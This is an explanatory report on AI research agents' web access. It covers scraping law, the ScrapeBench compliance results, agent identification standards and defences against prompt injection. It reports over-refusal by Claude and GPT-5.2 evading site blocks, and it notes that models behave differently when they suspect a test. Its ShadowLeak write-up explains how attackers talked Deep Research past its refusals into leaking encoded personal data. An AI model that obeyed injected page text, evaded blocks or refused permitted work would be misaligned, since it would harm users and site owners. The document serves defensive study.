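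The ruling gives research agents less protection than it may seem to. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the result could change if an AI company's own servers contacted the website or if the company had more control over the agent. Most of the research agents described so far, including Anthropic's fetch tool and Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm, contact websites from company machines rather than the user's computer. But these agents mostly read public pages, whereas Comet's assistant entered password-protected accounts, so a site owner might find it harder to show that the access was unauthorised.

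The court also left open claims under contract and tort law, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. That may leave users exposed to legal claims, and in comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. He sees no easy answer, because if courts enforce every site's terms, people will have to check whether they may visit each service they use. He also thinks site owners need some legal power against hostile visitors and have clear preferences that the law might respect.

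Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. It argued that owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents entering their systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

In the latest known step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity in it of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns direct contact between the two companies' servers, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the August ruling was based. No court has yet made a final decision on any of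 the claims.

By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, and that Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works well for purchases, where the shop has to deliver and handle returns, but less well for an agent that only reads a public price.

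### ScrapeBench: do agents follow the rules?

The lawsuits concern companies' decisions, whereas *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested what the models do when nobody has decided for them. The researchers started with the 3,000 most visited websites in Google's Chrome data for February 2026 and removed adult sites, mostly non-English sites, sites unreachable from the United States and sites with conditional rules. Of the remaining 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service, their robots.txt or both, and 269 did not.

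The researchers asked six models to scrape each site's landing page. Each model had only a page-fetching tool, which it could use up to five times per site. Reading the terms or robots.txt was always allowed. The researchers recorded a violation if a model fetched any other page from a site with a prohibition, and an over-refusal if it fetched no other page from a site without one.

The models were tested with eight prompts. One contained only the task. Five others added a remark that most sites have rules, an instruction to comply, links to the rules, the full text of the rules, or the full text with an instruction to comply. The strongest combined the full text with a warning that failing to comply might break the law, and the last told the model to ignore the rules. The table shows how often each model avoided sites whose rules prohibited access.

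| | Task only | Links to the rules | Text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

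Telling the models that most sites have rules made almost no difference. Directly instructing them to comply raised compliance to 40.1% for Claude and 26.8% for Gemini. Pasting in the text of the rules had the largest effect, raising compliance above 70% for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 even without a warning. Qwen's compliance hardly changed under any condition.

Claude's 99.7% in the last column looks like the best result in the table, but it came from refusing nearly everything. Under the same prompt, Claude also refused 98.5% of the sites that had no prohibition. Imperial and colleagues suspect that the phrase about ignoring the terms triggered a safety response, and the model then didn't look at what the site allowed. A program that always refused would score 100% on compliance, so a better measure is the gap between the two refusal rates:

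| | Refused prohibiting sites | Refused other sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75 points |
| Gemini, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 74 points |
| People, legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19 points |
| People, task only | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10 points |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1 point |

The participants were 180 Americans, 30 for each combination of three prompts and two kinds of site. Each decided about 15 sites by pressing a button, and those with the neutral prompt had no link to the rules on their screen. The abstract calls their compliance comparable to the agents', which doesn't fit the 48.9% and near-zero rates under the neutral prompt. But the participants weren't much better at separating the two groups of sites than a coin toss, which would refuse half of each group. They were cautious in general and only slightly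 more cautious where the rules required it. When shown the rules, Claude and Gemini separate the two groups far better than the participants did, although those participants had to click to open the rules.

### Whether one landing page is a fair test

Fetching a landing page once is about the mildest form of scraping. Anyone with a browser does the same thing, the load is negligible, and the owner put the page there to attract visitors. Most terms against scraping are presumably meant for people who copy a site in bulk. Imperial and colleagues say that a violation in their test isn't necessarily a violation of the law, since how binding terms and robots.txt are depends on the country and the purpose.

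Their definition of a prohibition is also very broad. Terms that forbid copying or reproducing content count as a ban on scraping, even if they never mention automated access. A robots.txt rule against one named AI crawler, such as ClaudeBot, also counts, even though it wouldn't apply to the test software, which called itself AcademicResearchBot. The prohibited group includes Wiktionary, which the Wikimedia Foundation runs under the same request limits for bots as Wikipedia, so an agent that reads one Wiktionary page is unlikely to be acting against the owner's wishes.

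Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 prohibit scraping only in their terms, which explains much of the low scores. The models had given a reason for 535 of the 1,260 violations the researchers examined. In almost 70% of those 535, the model had found that robots.txt allowed the visit and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permission. Checking only robots.txt is the usual convention for bots, and whether agents should do more is part of the dispute.

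The fetch tool probably made the models look worse at reading rules than they are. It cut every text response at 8,000 characters, while prompts with the terms pasted in could include up to 100,000 characters of them. A model that followed a link to a long legal page may never have seen the clause on scraping. Some links were also wrong. In one published example, the link to Microsoft's terms led to a page about recycling. Claude said it couldn't verify the actual terms, fetched the landing page and was marked as violating them. So the finding that GPT-5.2 opened the terms of 82.8% of sites but complied on only 14.2% is weak evidence that it ignores what it reads.

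The result for the neutral prompt holds despite these objections. A model that complied on 1% of all the prohibiting sites did so on about 16 of them. Even if all 16 were among the 602 sites whose robots.txt contains a prohibition, it would have complied on under 3% of those. These models did not check whether they had permission and act on the answer unless told to. The test also used the word "scrape", which a user asking about company directors would not use, so an ordinary research question is even less likely to prompt the model to check the rules.

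### How sites recognise agents

A site has to recognise agents before it can treat them differently. The easiest sign to check is the name in the request's headers, but any program can write any name there. Network addresses are harder to fake, and some AI companies publish the addresses their bots use. Sites and security companies also look at technical details of the connection, properties of the browser, and behaviour such as the pace and order of clicks. Together these traits form the fingerprint that Amazon blocked in Comet's case.

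Detecting bots takes a lot of work and produces errors in both directions. Amazon said that it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic, according to PYMNTS. Many bots pass as people, as Wikimedia's recount of its traffic showed. Defences also block harmless visitors. About 30% of the sites in Imperial and colleagues' study had protection that stopped the researchers' software from reading any page, including the terms of service, so the researchers opened those sites by hand. The same protection would block an agent that tried to check a site's rules first.

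An honest agent has a practical reason to identify itself, because a site owner who can't tell agents apart will tend to block all of them. Wikimedia already gives higher request limits to clients that identify themselves.

### Manifests, signatures and payment

Several proposals try to repair the gaps in robots.txt. They answer different questions, so a site could use more than one.

| Mechanism | Question it answers |
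|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which addresses may a bot fetch? |
| Permission manifest | What may an agent do on a page, and how often? |
| AIPref | May a company train on or store the content? |
| Web Bot Auth | Who sent this request? |
| Pay per Crawl | What does access cost? |

The most detailed design for a permission manifest is the one by Marro and colleagues, a file called agent-permissions.json. Its main part is a list of rules, each with an action, the page elements it covers, and whether the action is allowed. For example, a site could let agents read everything at up to 30 pages a minute but forbid them to submit forms:

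```
{ "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
    { "max_requests": 30, "window_seconds": 60 } } },
{ "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "*", "allowed": false }
```

The software that controls the agent's browser can check these rules before it passes on a click, so compliance doesn't depend on the model. A rule can also require a person's confirmation. The file may list an API that the owner would prefer agents to use, which could be the most valuable entry for a research agent. The file also contains guidelines in ordinary language, such as a rule that agents creating an account must add "bot" to the username. Software can't enforce these guidelines mechanically, so it has to show them to the model, which gives a hostile site another place to put a prompt injection.

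*InSTA* (Trabucco and colleagues, 2025), which generated training tasks for agents on 150,000 websites, proposed a similar file named agents.txt. At that scale an operator can't ask each owner, so only a file that software can read would work. Visitors can ignore both proposed files, just as they can ignore robots.txt, and the files are of little use until the popular agent frameworks read them by default. Marro and colleagues have built a library for agents and a tool that writes manifests for site owners, which shows that the design works but not that anyone has adopted it.

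Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove its identity to a site. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private, and publishes the other at a known address on its own website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the site's name and an expiry time. The receiving site uses the published key to check the signature. Another program can copy an agent's name but can't forge its signature, and the expiry time limits the reuse of an intercepted one. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent in 2025, and Cloudflare's network can verify them. Adoption is still far from widespread, though, if Amazon is right that Muse, launched more than a year later, doesn't identify itself at all.

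A valid signature proves who sent a request, but not what the sender will do with the page. It does let operators build a reputation, so a site owner can admit one that has behaved well and refuse one that hasn't. The owner also knows whom to contact. However, sites may come to demand signatures from everyone, and a few large network companies may decide whose signatures count, which would hurt small research groups most.

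Payment can compensate sites for the readers they lose to agents. The web has had a status code for it, 402 ("payment required"), since 1992, but it went unused because sites relied on advertising and subscriptions. Under Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl, as Marro and colleagues describe it, a site requests payment from a recognised crawler, and a broker handles identity, price and settlement if the crawler accepts. At an assumed price of one cent per page, the question about seventy boards would cost 70 cents, and a 4,000-page task would cost $40. Wasteful fetches would then cost the operator money as well as the site, giving both a reason to avoid them. However, the scheme needs a central broker and does little for a small site that nobody is willing to pay for. Cloudflare introduced it in 2025 as a limited trial, and it is unclear how many AI companies pay for agents' visits.

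### A procedure for the fetch layer

Operators don't have to wait for these standards. The most important step is to check permission in the fetch layer rather than leave it to the model. Claude scored 85.9% on ScrapeBench, the best result that didn't come from refusing everything, but at that rate it would still visit about 230 of the 1,626 sites against their stated rules. Someone also had to paste in the rules for every site. Software that reads robots.txt gives the same result every time, and text on a hostile page can't change it.

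1. Read robots.txt before the first request to a site, keep the copy for no more than a day, and apply it to every agent. Training runs, tests and scheduled jobs should always follow it. For user-triggered fetches the companies disagree, but following it there too is the safer default, especially for tasks that open many pages. The operator can still let a person approve an exception for a single page.

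2. Keep a separate list of what the terms of service allow, because robots.txt would reveal a prohibition on only 602 of the 1,626 sites. A person can start with the sites that the agents visit most. A model can help if reading the terms is its only job. GPT-5.2, which as an agent rarely obeyed the terms, classified them for Imperial and colleagues and agreed with the researchers' own labels 97.9% of the time on a sample. The list should distinguish a ban on automated access from an ordinary copyright notice.

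3. Give the agent a stable name and put a contact address in the same header. Someone at the company has to read the messages that arrive there. Training and user-triggered fetches should have different names, so that an owner can refuse one and accept the other. Where the operator can sign requests, it should.

4. Record every refusal, with the time, the address, the rule or response behind it, and whether the site, the fetch layer or the model refused. The last distinction is useful because models also refuse without good reason. In another of ScrapeBench's examples, Claude left the site of the car rental company Budget alone because it couldn't display the terms. The fetch layer should tell the orchestrator about a refusal as well as the subagent, or the orchestrator may send another subagent to the same page. The final answer should tell the user which sources were closed.

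5. Treat a block as an answer. The agent should not come back under another name, from another network address or through another company's service. In ScrapeBench, GPT-5.2 used outside page-reading services for 409 sites, in a few cases after the site had blocked it. The model may have seen this only as a way round a technical fault. The fetch layer has to recognise such a request as a visit to the original site and apply that site's rules.

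Not every error is a block, so the fetch layer needs a fixed response to each kind:

| What the site returns | What the fetch layer does |
|---|---|
| No robots.txt exists (404) | Assumes the file sets no rules and checks the list of terms |
| A server error in place of robots.txt | Treats the site as closed until it can read the file |
| "Forbidden" (403) for one page | Leaves that page alone |
| A puzzle meant to keep out programs, or a notice that agents may not enter | Stops all agents' visits to the site and alerts a person |
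| "Payment required" (402) | Pays only within a budget that a person has approved |
| "Too many requests" (429) | Waits, then continues more slowly |

Some blocks are accidental: a security service may have stopped the agent under a default setting that the site's owner never looked at. To fix this, someone at the operator can write to the owner and ask for access. In the meantime, the agent can usually find the fact elsewhere. For example, if one of the seventy companies blocks agents from its website, the agent can get the directors' names from the company's filings with the regulator.

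## Handling hostile and unreliable pages

A page that an agent is allowed to open can still mislead it. The page may be wrong, or it may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction.

### From the page to the orchestrator

Suppose one of the seven subagents working on the question about seventy companies' boards opens a business directory. The directory's owner has used white text on a white background to ask AI systems to name a certain consultant as a director of every company listed.

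1. The fetch tool converts the page to plain text. The colours disappear, so the hidden sentence looks like any other.
2. The text enters the subagent's context window alongside the orchestrator's instructions. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where a page starts and ends and train the model not to obey anything in between, but this only makes obedience less likely.
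3. The subagent follows the sentence and adds the consultant to its list.
4. It returns the list to the orchestrator, without the hidden sentence.
5. The orchestrator merges the list with six others and writes the answer.

Nothing looks suspicious by the last step. An attacker could go further and get the subagent to include an instruction in its summary, such as a recommendation to check the other sixty companies in the same directory. If the orchestrator follows the recommendation, all seven subagents will read the attacker's page.

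Researchers have not yet measured well how often orchestrators pass on such claims. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5, of Anthropic's safety assessment. The review cited preliminary internal evidence that when Opus 5 directs other agents, it can relay their claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to study such settings.

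The consultant's name in the final table is an example of a changed answer. This harm requires no special tools, so it can affect an agent that only reads. It doesn't require an injection either, since an ordinary false statement has the same effect. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

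A changed action is something the agent does that the user did not ask for, such as sending a message, buying something or opening hundreds of pages on one site. The damage depends on which tools the agent has.

An agent can also leak private data through the address of a later request. If an injected instruction causes it to add the user's name to the end of a web address and open the result, the name appears in the site's server log, whether or not the page exists. An agent that can only read pages can still leak data this way, because every fetch sends the requested address to the site.

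### How volume changes the odds

If each page has probability p of misleading the agent, and the pages are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| p | 70 pages | 1,000 pages | 4,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 10% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 63% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A risk that looks negligible for one page becomes likely over 1,000 pages and nearly certain for an agent swarm that opens 4,000. The risk per page, p, is the share of pages that contain an injection multiplied by the chance that the model follows it, and choosing a value for it is difficult.

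Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the best estimate of the first factor in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then separated real injections from articles that discuss them. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The most susceptible group of models followed them 8% of the time. At these rates, the risk from 1,000 randomly chosen pages is below 0.1%, so the 63% in the table applies to a much more hostile set of pages than a random sample of the web.

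But agents find pages through search, so an attacker who writes a page for one topic and gets it to rank well can reach almost every agent that asks about that topic. The chance that such an agent receives the attacker's page rises from one in 124,000 to nearly one. The risk to each user is then close to the chance that the model follows the page's text, however few pages the agent opens. The same page also reaches more users as more people ask about the topic.

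Searches for obscure facts add to the risk. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest concentration on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million. Their total is a minimum, because their search would miss injections in other languages, in images, or in unfamiliar wording, as well as pages that a site shows only to AI agents.

The assumption of independence also fails. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, and the 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts. A model that ignores a template on one page will probably ignore it on the next thousand. Suppose 1,000 pages fall into 20 groups of 50, and the model follows the text on either every page in a group or none. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 2%. The expected number of misleading pages is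 still one, because each success produces 50 of them, and 50 pages in agreement look like strong confirmation to an orchestrator.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show the same clustering. Attackers made 10 attempts in each of 129 browsing scenarios, and 3.70% of the attempts succeeded against the model without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 40 scenarios. Instead, all the successes came from 11 scenarios, where about 43% of attempts worked. Sending ten subagents to one hostile page therefore creates much less than ten times the risk of sending one, but the ten readings are also a poor check on each other.

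### What site owners put on their pages

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had placed on the site, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, which would ruin a scraper's output. In a notice on 540 pages, one site declared itself the authoritative source on a topic and told AI systems to trust no other.

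Some of these texts are statements about permission, such as a template notice that AI systems may not use the content. An agent should not obey commands on a page, but its operator should respect the owner's wishes. The fetch layer should therefore treat such a notice as an access rule and pass it to whoever maintains the list of sites' terms.

Khodayari and colleagues then gave 13 models 100 of the pages to summarise, each in four formats:

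| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the most dangerous format because it removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. The two longest formats had low rates of followed injections partly because many of those pages overflowed the model's context window and produced no answer. A structured snapshot looks like the best compromise. Small models reading plain text followed 8.0% of the injections, which is a concern for systems that use them as subagents to save money. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

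The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent would also have changed its actions. Most of the pages were also crude, and a page written to deceive a research agent about a particular subject would be harder to resist.

### Tests with planted search results

Dong and colleagues tested that harder case. They wrote 300 harmless questions, generated an unreliable page for each, and added it to genuine search results. The pages carried five kinds of risk: injections, misinformation, biased material, advertising and harmful content. They tested 17 models between September and November 2025, so the scores are for an older generation. Attack success ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

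The way the agent searched also made a large difference, as the results for GPT-4.1-mini show:

| How the agent searched | Injection | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, with the results handed to the model | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Up to three searches, chosen by the model | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| Deep research, with up to three rounds of two searches | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

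Deep research nearly eliminated successful injections, but misinformation still worked more than three-quarters of the time. The stronger models had the same weakness. GPT-5 followed none of the injections when it chose its own searches, but it remained vulnerable to other risks. A false statement contains no command for the model to recognise, and the model has no earlier knowledge of recent events to check it against.

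More searching lowered the attack rate only when the software required it. When the model could choose how many searches to run, raising its limit from three to nine left the rate at about 74%, because it usually stopped early. When it had to use all nine, the rate fell to 36.7%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the planted page appeared only in the first set of results and every further search returned genuine pages. The rate would fall less if the attacker's page also ranked for the follow-up queries.

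These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the team kept only test cases that had already fooled a weaker model, and every question came with a bad page. To see how common unreliable pages are in ordinary searches, Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 top-ranked results and classed 380 (4.3%) as content farms or similarly unreliable sites. At that rate, an agent opening 70 results would meet about three. In a separate trial with 1,000 health questions, turning on search changed the agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

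Users are unlikely to notice a planted page's effect on an answer. When models chose their own searches, an automatic grader rated the answers slightly more helpful with the planted page (92.2 out of 100) than without it (91.4). The grader measured how useful an answer seemed and didn't check whether it was true.

### Attack rates for models that browse

The companies that build browsing models run their own attacks before release. Anthropic's test of 129 scenarios gave these results for models with extended reasoning turned on:

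| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 is more powerful than Sonnet 5 but was about thirty times as easy to attack, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model is more resistant. With the full safeguards, an attack has to get past both probes that flag text in tool results resembling an injection and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run.

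No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios tested with these safeguards on. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios. Persistent attackers can also succeed when the average success rate is low. In a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, only 0.56% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

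Anthropic also reports results for other companies' models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, made up of 1,130 attacks selected because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the later Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

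Such numbers are only useful if models behave the same way outside the test. *WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, examined 4,608 runs by six leading models on four published injection benchmarks. When asked what a run was for, the models identified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as tests. On three benchmarks, models also said they suspected a test without being asked.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested changes the results. On the DoomArena benchmark, adding an explicit cue that the task was an evaluation lowered the attack rate by 10.9 percentage points, while a cue of the same length on another subject did not lower it. The standard attack rate on DoomArena was 22.3%, so if that was the starting point, the cue cut it by about half. The effect of suspicion in the original test could be larger, since many models had apparently guessed its purpose without a cue.

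Li and colleagues then built 50 tasks that were more realistic, on which 80.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 22.3% on the DoomArena benchmark and 27.0% on WASP. Realism doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new tasks were also designed to be challenging and the attacks adapted to the model. This suggests that a low published attack rate is weak evidence of safety unless the tester also reports how often the model recognised the test. An operator can add a better check by planting harmless injections on its own pages and recording how often its agents follow them during normal work.

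### ShadowLeak: a leak from a deployed research agent

In September 2025 the security company Radware (2025) announced that it had extracted private data through ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users could let the agent read their email as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains how the attack combined access to both.

The attacker sent the user an email that looked like a note about company restructuring. It contained instructions, which could be invisible to a human reader, to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open the attacker's "lookup" page with those details in the URL. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails, the agent read this message along with the others and sent the details to the attacker, without asking the user or displaying anything.

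At first the agent refused direct requests to send personal data, and later it searched for the suspicious URL instead of opening it. Radware's researchers made progress by naming the agent's browsing tool, describing failures as connection problems and asking the agent to keep trying. It still wouldn't put readable personal details in a URL, so the final email asked it to encode them first, supposedly for security. The name and address looked like a meaningless string by the time the request reached the software that opens pages, so a filter that searched outgoing URLs for personal names would have missed them.

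Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of an email that is evidently the same one and reports a 50% success rate. Radware had several variants, which may explain the difference, and either rate would be serious in a product with many users. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software at the victim's company could not have seen it.

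Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3, but Radware's account doesn't describe the fix. According to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), Radware later found another flaw, ZombieAgent, which also affected Deep Research and which OpenAI patched in December. The earlier fix evidently hadn't closed every route of attack.

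### Keeping page text apart from instructions

The easiest defence is to remove text that a human visitor couldn't see. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages they had found, about 92% of the injections that remained in normally visible elements, such as paragraphs, were hidden by colour, size or position. Removing hidden text doesn't require a model's judgement, but it can also delete useful text in menus that open with a click, and it doesn't stop injections that visitors can see.

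It is safer to check pages for reliability in a separate model call than to add the check to the subagent's instructions. When Dong and colleagues added a reminder to the model that some websites might be unreliable, it made little difference. A separate filter worked better. GPT-4.1-mini, used only to judge search results, caught 44.2% of the planted pages and roughly halved successful attacks. When the same model worked as the agent, it often relied on pages that it could identify as unreliable when asked.

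Developers disagree about how well such filters can work. OpenAI argues that they usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. Anthropic reported that its first safeguards for browsing reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 13.8% to 10.8%, but that improved ones reduced it to 1.9%. Both can be right, because Anthropic's attackers were trying to cause harmful actions, and a system can block an action even if it missed the text behind it. There is no forbidden action to block if the attacker only wants to put a false sentence in a report.

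Developers can also train models against simulated attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that tries to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals do. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

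An operator should test the model that reads the pages, which in many systems is smaller than the orchestrator. Small models are also improving. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported progress in Claude Haiku 5.5 in October.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Since some injections will get through, OpenAI recommends designing the system so that a successful one does little damage. An attacker needs a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous once they do. Deep Research had both in one context, where it could read a stranger's email and use a tool that could send data anywhere.

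A research system can use different subagents to read the web and to read private files. Those that read the web receive only a question and have no access to email, files or the user's earlier conversations. Another subagent reads the private files and can't open web pages. If a hostile page misleads a subagent that reads the web, that subagent can leak only its question, so the question must not contain private details.

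The orchestrator remains a weak point because it receives results from both the web and private files. A web reader's summary could suggest a further search that includes the user's salary, and the orchestrator might put the figure in its next instruction. Web readers can reduce this risk by returning answers in a fixed form, such as a name, a date and a source, which leaves little room for instructions. The system can also finish all web research before it opens any private files. Neither measure prevents false answers, and the second rules out research that depends on what the files contain.

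Restricting which addresses an agent can open protects against leaks even when one agent holds both kinds of data. A list of trusted sites can fail because many respectable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted address can end up at the attacker's. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule. The agent may open an address automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address just created to include someone's name won't be in the crawler's index, so the agent must look for another source or ask the user to approve the link.

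This rule would have stopped the request in ShadowLeak, but an attacker could still extract small amounts of data. They could publish one page for every letter of the alphabet, wait for the crawler to index the pages, and persuade the agent to open them in an order that spells out a name. Anthropic's fetch tool blocks made-up addresses but has a similar gap, because a hostile page can supply a set of ready-made addresses. The fetch layer can check for this pattern, since few legitimate tasks involve visiting dozens of nearly identical addresses in quick succession.

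The rule also disadvantages sites that asked OpenAI not to catalogue them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before using any link to such a site. One question is tolerable in a chat, but if 2% of the addresses in a 4,000-page task needed approval, the user would get 80 questions and probably stop reading them. A system that opens many pages should refuse unverified addresses by default and list them in its final report.

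### Checking the evidence before it reaches the user

Rules about source quality reduce the number of bad pages an agent reads. Anthropic's system initially favored content farms, which shows why a search engine's ranking isn't enough. For the board question, the rule could be to use company filings first, then the company's own website, and to use a directory only to find one of those. A filter can also remove known content farms from the results before a subagent sees them.

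Such rules apply to a whole site, but the risk often comes from one contribution to it, such as a hostile posting on a trusted job board. Strict rules also exclude personal sites and small archives, which are sometimes the only sources for a fact. An operator can keep those sources but require confirmation before the agent relies on them.

In tests by Dong and colleagues, agents that received fewer results per search were easier to mislead, because one bad page then made up a larger part of what they read. Cutting the number of results to save tokens therefore makes agents more vulnerable to bad pages.

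Subagents should return short quotations with their sources instead of bare conclusions. For each director, the orchestrator would receive the name, the sentence that supports it, the page's address and the time it was fetched. Ordinary software can then search the stored page for the sentence to catch any quotation the subagent invented. In the earlier example, the quotations and sources would at least show the orchestrator that the consultant's name came from a line addressed to AI systems, and that the same directory was the source for ten companies.

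Quotations prove only that the page contained the words. They also bring the attacker's text, which a summary might have filtered out, closer to the orchestrator. Limiting each quotation to a sentence or two and running it through the injection filter used for web pages reduces that danger.

Independent cross-checks are the main protection against misinformation. If two sources are each wrong 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in about 0.25% of cases, but if the second copied the first, both will be wrong in 5%. The checking subagent should therefore start from the original question without seeing the first answer, and use a different kind of source, such as a filing to check a news report. Reading the same page again adds little, as the clustering in Anthropic's tests shows.

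To limit the extra traffic, an operator can reserve cross-checks for claims that rest on a single low-quality source, contradict another result or would have serious consequences if wrong. For the board question, that might mean rechecking five companies instead of seventy.

### Filtering harmful material from training data

Some of the pages a developer stores for training may contain stolen personal data, working malware or sexual images of children. An injection filter looks for text meant to control the agent, so it would miss most of this material. It would also flag pages that are usually legal to keep. The developer therefore needs a second filter that checks whether the company may hold a page and whether a model should learn from it.

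A filter for illegal material belongs in the fetch layer, where it can run before the system stores anything. A text-only agent can avoid most illegal images by not downloading images at all. A system that needs images can compare their digital fingerprints with lists of known illegal files, which identifies copies without requiring a person to look at them. Detecting new illegal material requires a classifier and, for uncertain cases, trained reviewers. The law on keeping and reporting such material differs between countries, so the developer needs a legal procedure before collection starts.

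When illegal pages are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more lawful pages than illegal ones. Suppose 100 pages in a collection of 10 million are illegal. A classifier that catches 95% of the illegal pages and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones will miss five illegal pages and flag about 100,000 lawful ones. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged pages will be illegal. Deleting every flagged page is acceptable because it removes only about 1% of the collection, but reporting them all would overwhelm the authorities with false alarms.

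By the time someone discovers a problem with a page, parts of it may be in the cache, the logs, the recorded rollouts and any question written from it. Each stored item should carry an identifier for the original page, so that one deletion removes every copy.

Injections need different treatment in a training collection. Khodayari and colleagues covered only about half of one monthly crawl, so the whole crawl probably contains about twice as many affected pages as they found. A developer could remove most known cases from the general collection by matching the common templates. It is better to keep a labelled set for practice than to discard them all, because an agent that never sees an injection in training has no chance to learn to ignore one. In this practice set, a rollout gets no reward if the agent follows the planted text.

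## Preventing harmful searches and misuse of browsing

An agent that resists every prompt injection can still do harm if its own user makes a harmful request. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but later training in how to search can make them refuse less often. A user can also use an agent for a harmful purpose without stating it, so the model sees no request it should refuse. Better training can restore refusals, but detecting an unstated purpose requires checks that cover the whole task.

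### What search training does to refusals

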